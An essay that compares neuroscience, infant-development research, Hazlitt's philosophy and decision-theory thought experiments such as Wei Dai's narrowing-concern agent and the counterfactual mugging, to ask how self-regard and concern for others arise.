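Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily reward does not explain concern for other people. A child might start by caring only about what happens to its own body and later come to care about others. Or it might start by responding to everyone's comfort alike and then learn to favour its own. In that case, self-regard would result from concern narrowing, as in Wei Dai's third design.

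A commenter on Wei Dai's post combined parts of both ideas. In this proposal, a child first forms the concept of a person, a being with a body and a mind, which it can apply to itself and others. The child then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates. How fast it learns concern for others depends on emotional contagion, the tendency to feel what other people seem to be feeling. Most people feel only part of what another person feels, so they end up somewhat selfish.

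The proposal assumes that what a child learns from its own pleasures and pains can carry over to other people. Two writers who study the brain partly to understand future AI systems disagree about whether this would happen without special circuits.

### Reward that spills over

A brain can't try out every situation, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new one will be. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, suggests that the brain learns a model that predicts reward from whatever the cortex is representing. Such a model makes similar predictions for similar situations. If the brain uses many of the same neurons to represent eating chocolate and watching someone else eat it, the model will predict some reward in both cases, even though only eating it has ever brought any.

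Millidge expects a lot of overlap between how a brain represents its own experiences and how it represents other people's, because keeping them entirely separate would require two versions of every concept and at least twice the storage and learning. For example, a girl who burned her hand on a stove would learn nothing about what the stove could do to her brother.

The theory predicts that people will care more about others the more those others resemble them. Millidge cites research in which people felt less empathy for species more distantly related to humans. He also mentions rats that would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat a painful shock. But resemblance can't be all that matters, since a student may have more in common with a stranger on his course than with his grandmother and still give up far more for her.

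Millidge excludes AIXI from the theory, because it doesn't have to learn which situations count as rewarding.

### Why the spillover should fade

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes (2024) replies by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike and people can eat both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta. The two taste different, so the brain learns a separate value for each. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns separate values for eating tofu and watching a friend eat it, since only eating it involves chewing and fills one's own stomach.

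A small calculation shows how this learning might go. Let a be the reward that a girl's brain expects whenever anyone eats chocolate, and let s be the extra reward it expects when she is the one eating. Eating chocolate gives her a reward of 10. If she has only ever eaten it alone, her predictions are correct when a and s are both 5. The first time she sees her brother eat some, she expects a reward of 5 and gets none. If she keeps watching him, and her learning rate is 0.4 as in the example of the coin, a falls to 3, then to 1.8, and after ten chocolates to 0.03. The next chocolate she eats herself is better than she expected, so s rises. Her predictions are correct for both her own chocolate and her brother's only when a is 0 and s is 10.

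The spillover could last if her brain had no s and so could not tell who was eating, but then she would not know when to chew. Without s, a would settle at around 5 if she and her brother ate equally often.

Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs may at some point enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doubts that the enjoyment would last even five minutes. Some of the same neurons are active when a girl eats chocolate and when she sees her brother eat it. This overlap would last, because she needs the concept of chocolate to understand both situations, but it wouldn't make her want him to have any.

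If this is right, ordinary learning can narrow a concern that briefly extended to others into self-regard, without an inborn description of the girl. Her brain only needs a signal that is present when she eats and absent when her brother does, and it gets several from her mouth. But the same learning would leave her with no concern for her brother, and people do care about each other. Byrnes concludes that human concern for others depends on its own inborn circuits.

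### Objections from readers

Byrnes had already raised the chocolate problem with Millidge in the comments on the earlier essay. Millidge answered that empathy often does fade, since people become less sensitive to sights they have seen many times. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain uses the spillover as a signal and adds a real reward or punishment, depending, for instance, on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This brings his view much closer to Byrnes's, because the added reward has to come from something other than generalisation.

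One reader of *Against empathy-by-default* thought it had missed the best argument for the opposing view, which is that other people are hard to predict, and the most efficient way to predict them may be to simulate them with one's own brain, which produces the same feelings. Another reader answered with the example of winning a strategy game by a last-minute comeback, where imagining the opponent's dismay made this reader smile. Byrnes accepts that people simulate one another, but a torturer can be good at that too, and he uses "empathy" only for a kindly motive.

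Adults still cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach, although the sight doesn't mean that anyone is about to hit them. Byrnes explains this by pointing out that a false alarm does little harm. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye came before a real blow only 2 per cent of the time, it would be worth tensing the stomach every time, so the brain should be slow to unlearn the habit. Giving away a kidney is a much greater sacrifice than tensing the stomach, so the explanation doesn't extend to people who give up a great deal to help others.

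A reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that the spillover might take the wrong form. A girl who sees her brother enjoying chocolate may learn that chocolate is good for her to eat, rather than that it is good when he eats it. If there is only one bar, that lesson makes them rivals.

A more promising objection is that other people's pleasures often do bring a reward. A small child probably gets more food and attention when its mother is well. If her happiness brings the child an average reward of 3, the child should learn to expect 3 from it rather than 0, even without a circuit for empathy. Byrnes replied that people drop such habits when their situation changes. As a child he was not allowed to drive, and driving would have been dangerous, but once he was old enough he started without hesitation. By the same reasoning, people who cared about their parents only for the rewards it brought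 should stop caring once they could support themselves.

Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, argued that people turn some useful habits into moral principles, which can outlast the circumstances that made them useful. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is also usually a good idea, but nobody thinks it's wrong not to use one. Barnett answered that he meant only some habits, probably those that help a person earn trust. This explains why having principles might be useful, but not how a brain that learned only from its own bodily rewards would come to treat stealing differently from failing to use a bookmark. Byrnes thinks people have an inborn drive to follow the norms of those they admire.

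### A reward for other people's feelings

If concern for others lasts because it brings a real reward, something in the brain has to produce that reward at the right times. *Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, uses fear of spiders to show how this might work. An inborn circuit can detect a large spider in view and respond with a punishing signal, but it cannot directly detect one that has gone behind the sofa. If the brain only learned to expect punishment in similar situations, it would find that none came once the spider was out of sight, and the fear would fade. But if a learned prediction can itself trigger the inborn circuit, the thought of the hidden spider brings a real punishment, so there is no prediction error to correct.

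If the same arrangement holds for the girl and her brother, and his enjoyment sets off an inborn circuit that gives her a reward of 2, then a settles at 2 and s at 8. She would still rather eat the chocolate herself, but she now cares whether he gets any.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes a circuit of this kind. Crude brainstem detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking signal that another person is there, which turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's, and a predictor that has learned only from one's own feelings can detect it. If the person counts as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. If they count as an enemy, the effects are reversed, which produces spite. Both effects are stronger when the person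 seems important, as a boss might.

This proposal is consistent with Alex Turner's doubts about what a genome can access, since its inborn parts respond to the senses and to signals about the body, while learning connects them to particular people. It also treats one's own feelings differently from other people's without needing a description of their owner, because one's own are the feelings the predictor learns from. But Byrnes calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he doesn't know where in the brain the setting for friend and enemy would be.

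A reward for other people's pleasure would not always make people kind. Someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can get relief by helping, but also by looking away. Byrnes thinks people help partly because of a second reward, for winning the approval of others. The dictator game offers some support for this, because dictators gave about half as much when even the experimenter could not see their choices. They still gave something, so approval from people who could see their choices can't be the only motive.

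*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that sharing feelings comes first and separating one's own from other people's comes later. It proposes that humans evolved circuits for predicting other apes, then used the same circuits to predict themselves. The brain would put its prediction of another person's happiness where it reads its own, and so share the feeling unless another signal blocked it. Self-regard would then depend on that signal. The essay presents part of this as speculation and doesn't explain how the signal would distinguish predictions about other people from predictions about oneself.

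### Simulated agents that share food

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tests what would make simulated agents with bodily needs share food. The idea came from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, could either eat or pass food to a partner, who had no other food and could only wait. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stayed low until the agent ate. A run ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

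The possessor learned from changes in its drive, like Keramati and Gutkin's animals. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of it, with 20 runs of each:

| Version | Can it see the partner's energy? | Does the partner's drive add to its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often |
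| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

In the last two versions, the possessor's total drive was

D = D of possessor + 0.5 × D of partner

An agent's own drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. A hungry possessor therefore reduced its total drive by about 2.9 when it fed itself. Feeding a hungry partner reduced the possessor's total drive by about 1.5 if the two were coupled in this way, and by nothing if they were not. Only the coupled possessors kept their partners alive for long.

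The uncoupled possessors' failure to pass food on follows from the rules. A possessor that eats will have high energy at the next step, while one that passes the food on may not, so eating is always better for its own body. Even when it can see that its partner is hungry, it has no reason to use that information.

Yoshida and Man got the same result in two more complicated settings. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Either agent might have needed the other's help, and both ran on the same neural network, but they did not learn to help without coupling.

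The selfish agents let their partners starve, even though this ended the run for both, because a well-fed agent gained almost nothing by living longer. Agents received reward only for a fall in drive, so each meal did little more than make up for the hunger before it. An animal that feared death or enjoyed company might have learned to share for selfish reasons.

In these simulations, the agents received the partner's energy level directly from the computer. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) made the possessor infer it. Each agent had an outward expression, five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the partner's expression.

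In the row of five positions, a partner that began at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps. When the possessor could read the partner's need but was not coupled to it, runs averaged 342 steps, so the partner got little or no food. When the possessor was also coupled to the partner, runs averaged 2,812 steps. They averaged 1,182 steps when the possessor was coupled but had not been trained to read its own expression. Yoshida and Man had not expected a possessor without this training to help at all.

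These agents learned about another's need from their own bodies, much as Millidge would expect. But they acted on it only because the researchers had added the partner's drive to the agents' own. The researchers also chose the weight of 0.5, which makes the agents self-regarding but not entirely selfish.

The simulations are not a strong test of Millidge's theory, however. The cognitive possessor received its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, so it had little opportunity to confuse them. A better test would use agents that had to learn general concepts such as hunger from experience, and would measure how long any spillover lasted.

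### What newborns can tell apart

When something touches a newborn's cheek, the baby often turns towards it with an open mouth, as if looking for a nipple. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) found that newborns did this nearly three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched the cheek as when their own hand did. This is evidence against the idea that newborns' concern is undivided simply because they can't tell their own bodies from anyone else's.

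A baby that touches its own cheek feels the touch in both its hand and its face, and feels its arm move. So the body provides a signal like s from very early on, and the baby can respond to it without any concept of itself. But a baby that can tell its own touch from someone else's doesn't necessarily care more about its own comfort, and the experiment did not test whether it does.

Newborns also tend to cry when they hear another newborn crying. Martin and Clark (1982), in *Distress crying in neonates*, played recordings to babies about a day old. Calm babies often began to cry at the sound of another newborn, but hardly responded to a recording of their own crying. Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999) also found that newborns showed more distress at another baby's cry than at their own, in *Can newborns discriminate between their own cry and the cry of another newborn infant?*

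Some psychologists have taken this as an early form of empathy, in which the baby catches another's distress. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) question that interpretation in *Do infants really experience emotional contagion?* A cry may upset a baby simply because it is an unpleasant noise. A baby's weak response to its own cry doesn't rule this out, because the baby has heard that cry since birth and may be used to it. It also may not recognise the recording as its own, since it normally hears its voice partly through the bones of its skull.

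Byrnes's argument suggests that if babies cried at other babies' cries because of a mistaken generalisation, they should soon stop. Geangu and colleagues (2010), in *Contagious crying beyond the first days of life*, played another baby's cries of pain to infants aged one, three, six and nine months, and found no decline in distress with age. This counts against a generalisation that learning quickly corrects. It fits an inborn response to another's distress, but it fits a dislike of the noise equally well, and a baby that only disliked the noise would be content once it could no longer hear the crying, even if the other baby was still in pain.

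### Concern before self-recognition

Researchers therefore look for babies who attend to the person in distress without becoming very upset themselves. In *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011) followed 37 infants and observed how they responded when their mother or another child was distressed. The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday, and some seemed to be trying to find out what was wrong. They rarely became distressed themselves. They rarely helped until their second year, but those who had shown more empathy in the first year helped more in the second.

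In *Caring babies*, Davidov and colleagues (2021) studied 165 infants and reported signs of concern from the age of three months. They had to judge this from the babies' faces, sounds and movements, and a worried look at three months might be only puzzlement. If the concern is real, it appears long before most children recognise themselves in a mirror. The finding doesn't show that concern is inborn, because three months is plenty of time to learn from being fed and comforted.

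According to Doris Bischof-Köhler, empathy begins in a child's second year. In *Empathy and self-recognition in phylogenetic and ontogenetic perspective* (2012), she describes experiments in which 126 children saw a playmate in distress. Almost all the children who could recognise themselves in a mirror showed compassion and tried to help. Children who could not recognise themselves were puzzled or indifferent. On her account, a child who can form an idea of itself can also put itself in another person's place while understanding that the distress is the other person's.

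Mirror recognition and helping both become common at around the same age, so they could be correlated without one depending on the other. *Cognitive and social influences on early prosocial behavior in two sociocultural contexts* (Kärtner, Keller and Chaudhary, 2010) compared 19-month-olds in Berlin and Delhi and found a link between mirror recognition and helping in Berlin but not in Delhi. This suggests that children don't need to recognise themselves in a mirror before they can help.

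### Learning concern at two rates

These findings count against the order of events that Wei Dai's commenter proposed. If concern for others requires the concept of a person, and mirror recognition shows when a child has that concept, infants should show no concern at three or eight months. A defender could answer that early concern needs only some simpler concept and that helping needs the full one, which would fit Bischof-Köhler's results. But a newborn cries for milk before it has much of a concept of anything, so at least the beginnings of concern for itself can't depend on the concept of a person.

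A different problem with the idea of two learning rates is that slower learning only delays equal concern. Suppose that a child's own comfort and other people's comfort each bring it a reward of 10, but that it learns about its own at a rate of 0.4 and about theirs at a rate of 0.1. After five experiences of each, it values its own comfort at 9.2 and theirs at 4.1. After fifty, the values are 10 and 9.95. The child would strongly favor itself at first but hardly at all by the time it grew up. Lockwood's volunteers did learn more slowly for strangers than for themselves, but that difference would not by itself explain why self-regard lasts.

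The commenter's remark about contagion avoids this problem. If the child catches only part of other people's feelings, so that their comfort brings it a reward of 4 while its own brings 10, the values settle at 4 and 10 whatever the learning rates. Self-regard then lasts because the rewards differ, and a person who caught more of other people's feelings would have less self-regard. This works only if the caught feeling is a real reward, as in Byrnes's circuit. If it were only a prediction generalized from the child's own experience, learning would remove it.

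The evidence that early concern comes from contagion is weaker than the commenter assumed. If babies were mainly catching other people's distress, the 37 infants in the study should have become distressed themselves, but they rarely did. None of these studies of babies under a year old made them choose between their own comfort and someone else's, so the results can't show how much babies of that age favour themselves.

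Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) gave older babies such a choice in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*. An adult stranger dropped a piece of fruit where a 19-month-old could reach it and the adult could not. When the adult tried to get it back, 58 per cent of the babies handed it over, compared with 4 per cent when the adult showed no interest in it. In a second experiment, with different babies, who were due for a meal, 37 per cent still gave the fruit to an adult who reached for it, and none gave it to one who didn't. Babies with siblings were more likely to give, so experience at home may already have affected how much they put themselves first by that age.

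## Hazlitt's argument about the future self

A baby that keeps a piece of fruit for itself can already feel its own hunger. Adults also provide for needs they don't feel yet, for example by paying into a pension. In *An Argument in Defence of the Natural Disinterestedness of the Human Mind*, the main part of his *Essay on the Principles of Human Action* (1805), the English essayist William Hazlitt argued that people acquire a special concern for their own future rather than being born with it, and that this concern depends on the same ability as concern for others.

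According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Hazlitt*, he had the idea at sixteen or seventeen and took another ten years to express it to his satisfaction. The publisher printed 250 copies of the book, and most readers ignored it. Hazlitt later rated it above everything else he had written.

### Why nobody can feel a future pain

Hazlitt began with sensation, which connects a man with what he feels now, and memory, which connects him with what he felt before. When a man touches a red-hot iron, nobody else can feel or remember his burn, because no nerve runs from his hand to another person's brain. Hazlitt was willing to call people selfish where sensation and memory are concerned.

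An action can change only what happens next, not what someone felt yesterday or is feeling now. A pain that someone is trying to prevent doesn't exist yet, so it cannot affect him, and he has no faculty that shows him his future as memory shows him his past. He has to imagine the pain, and he can imagine other people's pains too. Hazlitt wrote, "I could not love myself, if I were not capable of loving others".

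One objection is that the person who will feel the pain is the same person who is acting now. Hazlitt answered that this shows only that the man *will* have an interest in the pain when it comes. He compared the man's life to a pier that workmen are building out into the sea. They can walk on the finished part, but someone who reasoned that the unfinished part must be equally safe because it is the same pier would fall in.

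Hazlitt's argument challenges the view that people favour themselves because they feel only their own pains. Feeling his own pain explains why a child pulls his hand out of a fire, a reaction Hazlitt thought had no more to do with self-love than a muscle spasm. But it doesn't explain why the child stays away from the fire the next day, when the fire is hurting neither him nor anyone else.

In a footnote, Hazlitt raised a problem similar to Wei Dai's puzzle. He wrote that anyone who thinks people are naturally selfish has to show how a man's own interests affect his mind in a way that other people's interests can't. Otherwise, the man might as well be attached to himself because of the length of his nose, the colour of his hair or a liking for his own name.

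### A hundred beings with one consciousness

Hazlitt had the idea while reading a speech that a French philosopher had written for an atheist at the Last Judgment. He wondered whether he should give up his own happiness after death to save twenty other people. The natural reason to refuse was that he would still have the same consciousness, so he himself would suffer and bitterly regret his choice.

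But if any being that had Hazlitt's consciousness after his death would be Hazlitt, God could give that consciousness to a hundred beings. Hazlitt asked whether he would have to care equally about all of them and, if he had to choose one as his real self, how he could decide which.

Hazlitt concluded that his future consciousness could not cause his present concern for his future self. God might later create one being with that consciousness, a hundred or none, without affecting Hazlitt's present self. His concern had to come from something already in his mind, such as his idea of what would happen to him.

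### How children learn to favour themselves

Hazlitt thought a child first pursues his own good because it is good, not because it is his. In Hazlitt's account, the strength of a desire depends on how clear an idea the child has of what he wants, and self-regard begins because he knows his own feelings better than other people's. He knows exactly what his own thirst feels like but has only a vague idea of his sister's, so he takes the cup for himself.

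Memory then increases the difference. A woman who has had toothache can easily imagine having it again next week, but she has to guess what a stranger's toothache is like. Memory also makes people feel connected with their past, so they mistakenly assume that they are connected with their future in the same way.

Habit makes the preference stronger still. People spend much of their time providing for their own needs, and Hazlitt thought they become attached to whatever they work for. As evidence he pointed to parents, who often love their children more than themselves. He argued that if people became attached to others only because of the pleasure they had received from them, they should love the people who had done most for them, rather than those for whom they had done most. But this is weak evidence for habit, since Hamilton's rule also predicts that parents will make sacrifices for their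 children.

Hazlitt thought that even the idea of oneself has to be learned. He recalled a man in the *Arabian Nights* with a silver thigh. Even if the thigh could feel, it would look the same to its owner as to anyone else, so he couldn't tell by sight that it was his. Hazlitt thought people learn which body is theirs mainly by touch, including the touch of one part of the body on another. This fits Rochat and Hespos's finding that newborns respond differently to their own hand on their cheek than to an experimenter's finger.

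If people use the same imagination to care about their future selves and about others, someone who has suffered a particular pain should fear it more for himself and feel more sympathy for others who have it. Hazlitt had dislocated his arm as a boy, and as an adult he felt a nervous twitch in it whenever he saw someone with a bandaged arm. He also thought that people who had never had a certain pain were often absurdly indifferent to those who had it. These are only anecdotes, and the twitch could be a reflex rather than sympathy.

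### Fear without imagination

Hazlitt assumes that only imagination can make an animal act on a pain it doesn't feel yet. Fear conditioning suggests otherwise. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before it gets an electric shock. After a few repetitions, it freezes when it hears the tone. If it has somewhere to go, it can learn to run there before the shock comes, and it doesn't have to picture its own future to do this.

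The learning rule from the coin example can describe this, with each shock lowering the value of the tone. If only shocks to the rat's own body change that value, the rat will learn to protect only itself, without needing a description of itself.

Hazlitt wrote long before these experiments, but he knew a similar theory from the work of David Hartley, an eighteenth-century physician. Hartley held that if a second impression often accompanies or closely follows a first, the first will eventually call up the second mechanically.

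Hazlitt would probably reply that conditioning needs no thought of a self. He said that a child who has burned himself shrinks from the fire because the idea of pain is unpleasant, not because he first reflects that the pain will be his. The rat's fear also comes from earlier shocks rather than the one ahead. If the experimenter disconnects the electricity, the rat will still freeze at the next tone. Conditioning therefore connects the rat with its past, as Hazlitt said memory does.

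Hazlitt would be right that the rat needs no idea of itself. But he also wanted to show that people have no natural preference for their own future, and a brain that learns only from one body's pains will start to protect that body after the first burn. The particular fears are learned, but the mechanism that produces them is inborn. Hazlitt might refuse to call this mechanism self-love, but it would still make each animal favour itself.

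Hazlitt also argued that association is too rigid to explain how people look after themselves. A child who has learned to walk at home can find his way around a strange house. If he could only repeat the movements that had worked at home, he would walk into doors and fall down the stairs. But he goes round a chair that has never hurt him, so he must be able to connect the idea of pain with a new object. Hazlitt argued that a mind that can do this can also connect the idea of pain with another person.

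The child's later experience differs between the two cases, however. Bumping into the new chair hurts him, which confirms that he was right to avoid it, but he feels nothing if his brother bumps into it. As in Steven Byrnes's argument about chocolate, the child can learn that all chairs are hard without learning to dread his brother's bruises.

Even if people use the same imagination for themselves and others, they may not give equal weight to everything they imagine. Hazlitt compared imagination to the eye, which sees one's own body as directly as other people's. But a man leaving a restaurant can see two coats equally clearly and want only his own. Similarly, an inborn pointer could give extra weight to imagined events that happen to the person imagining them. The pointer would already be in the brain, so Hazlitt's argument that the future cannot affect the present does not rule it out.

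Hazlitt accepted that hunger pushes people towards selfishness. He described a man who at first ignores his hunger to feed his companions, but grows so hungry that he can think of nothing else. Hazlitt thought the hunger makes the idea of eating more vivid. He denied that appetites amount to a general concern for oneself, because they often work against a person's lasting interests. For example, a drinker who has had a few glasses finds it harder to stop, however he will feel tomorrow.

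### Whether anticipation is more than imagination

The philosopher Theodore Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, partly agrees with Hazlitt. He imagines a man called Mitty who lives a dull suburban life by day and gets up every night to fight crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers the days, but Daytime Mitty neither remembers the nights nor knows about them. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Memory gives the later man a reason to identify with the earlier one, but not the other way around.

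Unlike Hazlitt, Sider thinks other relations, including intention and anticipation, connect people with their own future. Drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, he describes anticipating an experience as more than believing that it will happen. A woman who anticipates a swim expects that, when she is in the water, she will remember having looked forward to it. She can imagine a stranger's swim in detail without expecting the stranger to remember her looking forward to it. If Sider and Velleman are right, people can relate to their own future in a way they can't relate to anyone else's.

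Hazlitt could answer that the memory doesn't exist yet either, so the woman is only imagining one more thing. Sider's own description of Mitty gives this answer some support. Sider thinks that if Daytime Mitty learned that someone was going to torture Nighttime Mitty, he might be afraid at first, but would grow less afraid as he woke each morning remembering no pain. If Sider is right, anticipation depends partly on experience, as Hazlitt's theory requires. But Sider is guessing about an imaginary man, and people may disagree about how he would feel.

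### Measuring how close people feel to their future selves

Conditioning explains less well why a forty-year-old saves for retirement, since she has never been eighty and poor. If Hazlitt is right, her concern for her future self should depend on how well she can imagine that self, just as her concern for a stranger does.

The psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues studied such differences in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (2009). To measure what they called future self-continuity, they showed participants pairs of circles, with one circle for the present self and the other for the future self. The pairs ranged from completely separate to almost completely overlapping, and participants chose the one that best showed how connected the two selves felt.

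Participants also made 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now ($15 to $83) and a larger one ($30 to $85) after 10 to 75 days. People who saw more overlap between their two selves were more willing to wait, and they used more of the same adjectives to describe both selves. They also had more financial assets, even after the researchers allowed for age and education.

Feeling connected to their future selves might make people save, but the effect could also run the other way, because someone with a pension plan has a clearer picture of old age. EBRI's *Taking care of your future self*, from an American institute that studies employee benefits such as pensions, acknowledges a similar difficulty. Workers who have calculated how much they will need for retirement are much more likely to save, but they may already have had more empathy with their future selves.

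Hershfield and two colleagues used brain imaging to study an area near the front of the brain that responds more when people judge their own character than when they judge someone else's. It also responded more when participants judged their present selves than when they judged their future selves. Participants with a larger difference between these two responses were less willing to wait for money. The area might simply respond more when people know more about the person they are judging, so these results don't establish that participants thought of their future selves as strangers.

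Experiments that changed how people saw their future selves provide better evidence about causes. EBRI describes studies in which people who interacted with a virtual version of themselves in old age became more inclined to choose later rewards over immediate ones. This fits Hazlitt's view that a clearer idea of a person produces more concern for that person. A fuller test would also introduce participants to an equally lifelike older stranger and measure how much they would give up for him. If they still favoured their own future selves, clarity could not be the whole explanation.

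Bryan and Hershfield (2012) tested a related idea using employers' records of how much people saved. They compared an ordinary appeal to self-interest with a message about people's responsibility to their future selves. The responsibility message increased saving more, but only to the extent that people felt strongly connected to their future selves. Some people therefore seem to treat their future self as someone they owe something to.

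Much of the evidence comes from small or medium-sized groups that were easy to recruit. Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025) pointed out in *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity* that such groups reveal little about the link with saving in the whole population. They studied a nationally representative sample of more than 6,000 Americans.

Hazlitt's theory also implies that people who are good at imagining their own future should be good at imagining other people's. In eight studies with 9,570 American participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) investigated whether thinking about one's own future goes with a sense of responsibility for future generations. They consistently found that people who saw more overlap with their future selves also gave more thought to the future consequences of their actions. One would expect this if a single ability lay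 behind both kinds of concern, but a habit of planning ahead could produce the same result without making people any less partial to themselves.

### Parfit on caring less about one's distant future

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational for people to care less about a future self who seems less connected to them. In his view, people have a reason for special concern about their future because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These connections usually weaken over time. A woman of thirty will probably have far more in common with herself at thirty-one than at eighty, so she may rationally care less about the pains she will have at eighty.

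Parfit did not think this excused recklessness. He described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy's attitude to his future self resembles his attitude to other people, and Parfit suggested that harming this future self could be morally wrong for the same reason as harming someone else.

In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson bases an objection on one of Parfit's own examples. Some sleeping pills cause amnesia. Suppose a man takes one, stays awake for an hour, and the next morning remembers nothing from the second half of that hour. If only memory connections count, and they have to run forwards in time, then during the forgotten half-hour he has no reason for special concern about the man who will wake up in his bed.

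Now suppose he learns, just before he falls asleep, whether the pill was an ordinary sleeping pill or a deadly poison. On this version of Parfit's view, both answers should be equally bad news, because either way, no one in the morning will remember what he is thinking now. But the poison would terrify him, while the sleeping pill would hardly bother him.

A defender of Parfit can reply that the man will wake up with the same beliefs, desires and character. Gustafsson doubts that this is enough. The man had these traits before he took the pill, so they don't obviously depend on what went through his mind in the lost half-hour. If they count as connections because the same working brain preserves them, then the account relies on the brain as well as on psychology. Gustafsson concludes that psychological continuity alone cannot justify special concern for one's future. Hazlitt's theory could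 explain the man's terror of the poison as the result of a lifetime of looking after himself, whether or not that terror is justified.

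## What happens to self-regard when a person is copied

Hazlitt wondered what would become of his concern for himself if God gave his consciousness to a hundred beings. Decision theorists have since turned similar questions into problems with exact numbers. With these problems, we can work out what a self-regarding agent would choose if it followed its values exactly, and whether it would then want to keep those values. We can't learn from them how people would behave, because nobody has ever copied a person.

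### Concern that narrows with each observation

Wei Dai's third design for a selfish agent is a variant of his own updateless decision theory (UDT). Under most decision theories, an agent updates its probabilities based on what it has observed, then picks the action that looks best. A UDT agent works out which policy looked best before it had observed anything, then follows that policy in its situation. Its utility function ranks whole worlds and never changes.

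In the third design, the utility function does change, narrowing with each observation to those who have made the same one.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl all have this design and wake up in separate rooms with no memories. Ann and Ben see blue walls, while Carl sees red ones. Then each reads the number on the door, which is 1 for Ann, 2 for Ben and 3 for Carl.

| Stage | Ann cares about | Ben cares about | Carl cares about |
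|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | All three | All three | All three |
| After seeing the walls | Ann and Ben | Ann and Ben | Carl |
| After reading the number | Ann | Ben | Carl |

Suppose Ann can choose between a welfare of 6 for herself alone and a welfare of 4 for each of the three. Before she opens her eyes, sharing is worth 12 to her and keeping is worth 6. After she sees the walls, sharing is worth 8, still more than 6. After she reads the number, sharing is worth only 4, so she keeps everything.

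All three began with the same values and followed the same rule, yet each ended up devoted to a different person, namely themselves. Wei Dai wanted to explain this match between the person who cares and the person they care about, and here it arose without an inborn self-description.

However, the rule works far too quickly to be true of people. No two people see a room from the same angle, so a baby would lose all concern for everybody else, including its twin, within moments of opening its eyes. A gentler rule could reduce concern by 1 per cent for each difference in observation, but a hundred differences would leave 37 per cent of the original concern, and a thousand would leave almost none. The decline would have to stop somewhere, and the rule doesn't determine where. Wei Dai chose the original rule only to have something concrete to discuss, so its failure doesn't rule out every agent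 whose values change with what it observes.

Ann also stops caring about some versions of herself who never existed, such as the Ann who might have seen red walls if a coin had landed differently.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a bet in which this indifference is expensive. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people's choices without error, tells Ann that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

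Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings Ann nothing. Nesov closed off the easy ways out. Ann hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract to punish herself for refusing, and Omega will never come back.

An agent that values its own perceptions refuses to pay the $100. Wei Dai explained why with a simplified version of AIXI that considers only two environments, one for heads and one for tails, and gives each a probability of 0.5. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it raises the probability of the tails environment to 1, so it no longer counts the $10,000, only the loss of $100.

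The narrowing agent refuses for another reason. It can still take the heads world into account, but it has stopped caring whether the Ann in that world gets $10,000, because she never saw the coin land tails. An agent will pay if it has a fixed description of Ann that covers both versions of her. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a UDT agent will also pay, while agents that follow the two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, will refuse.

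One of Nesov's readers tried to make the bet more familiar. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. When the company reaches one man's house, only two tickets are left and no one has won. He is out, so his neighbour Bob buys one for him, and it loses. Another reader thought the man owed Bob the $100, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But the man has a reason to repay Bob that doesn't apply to Omega, since he will go on living next door to him. Bob might also have handed over the winnings even if the man would never have repaid him.

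Another participant changed the bet so that refusing always costs the agent money. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays out $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who care about the versions of themselves that might have existed always gain $9,900, while agents who don't care always get nothing, because the payout depends on what they would have done in a world they ignore. This is a good argument for paying in that bet, but in Nesov's original bet, the Ann who pays is $100 poorer, and a different Ann would have been rich.

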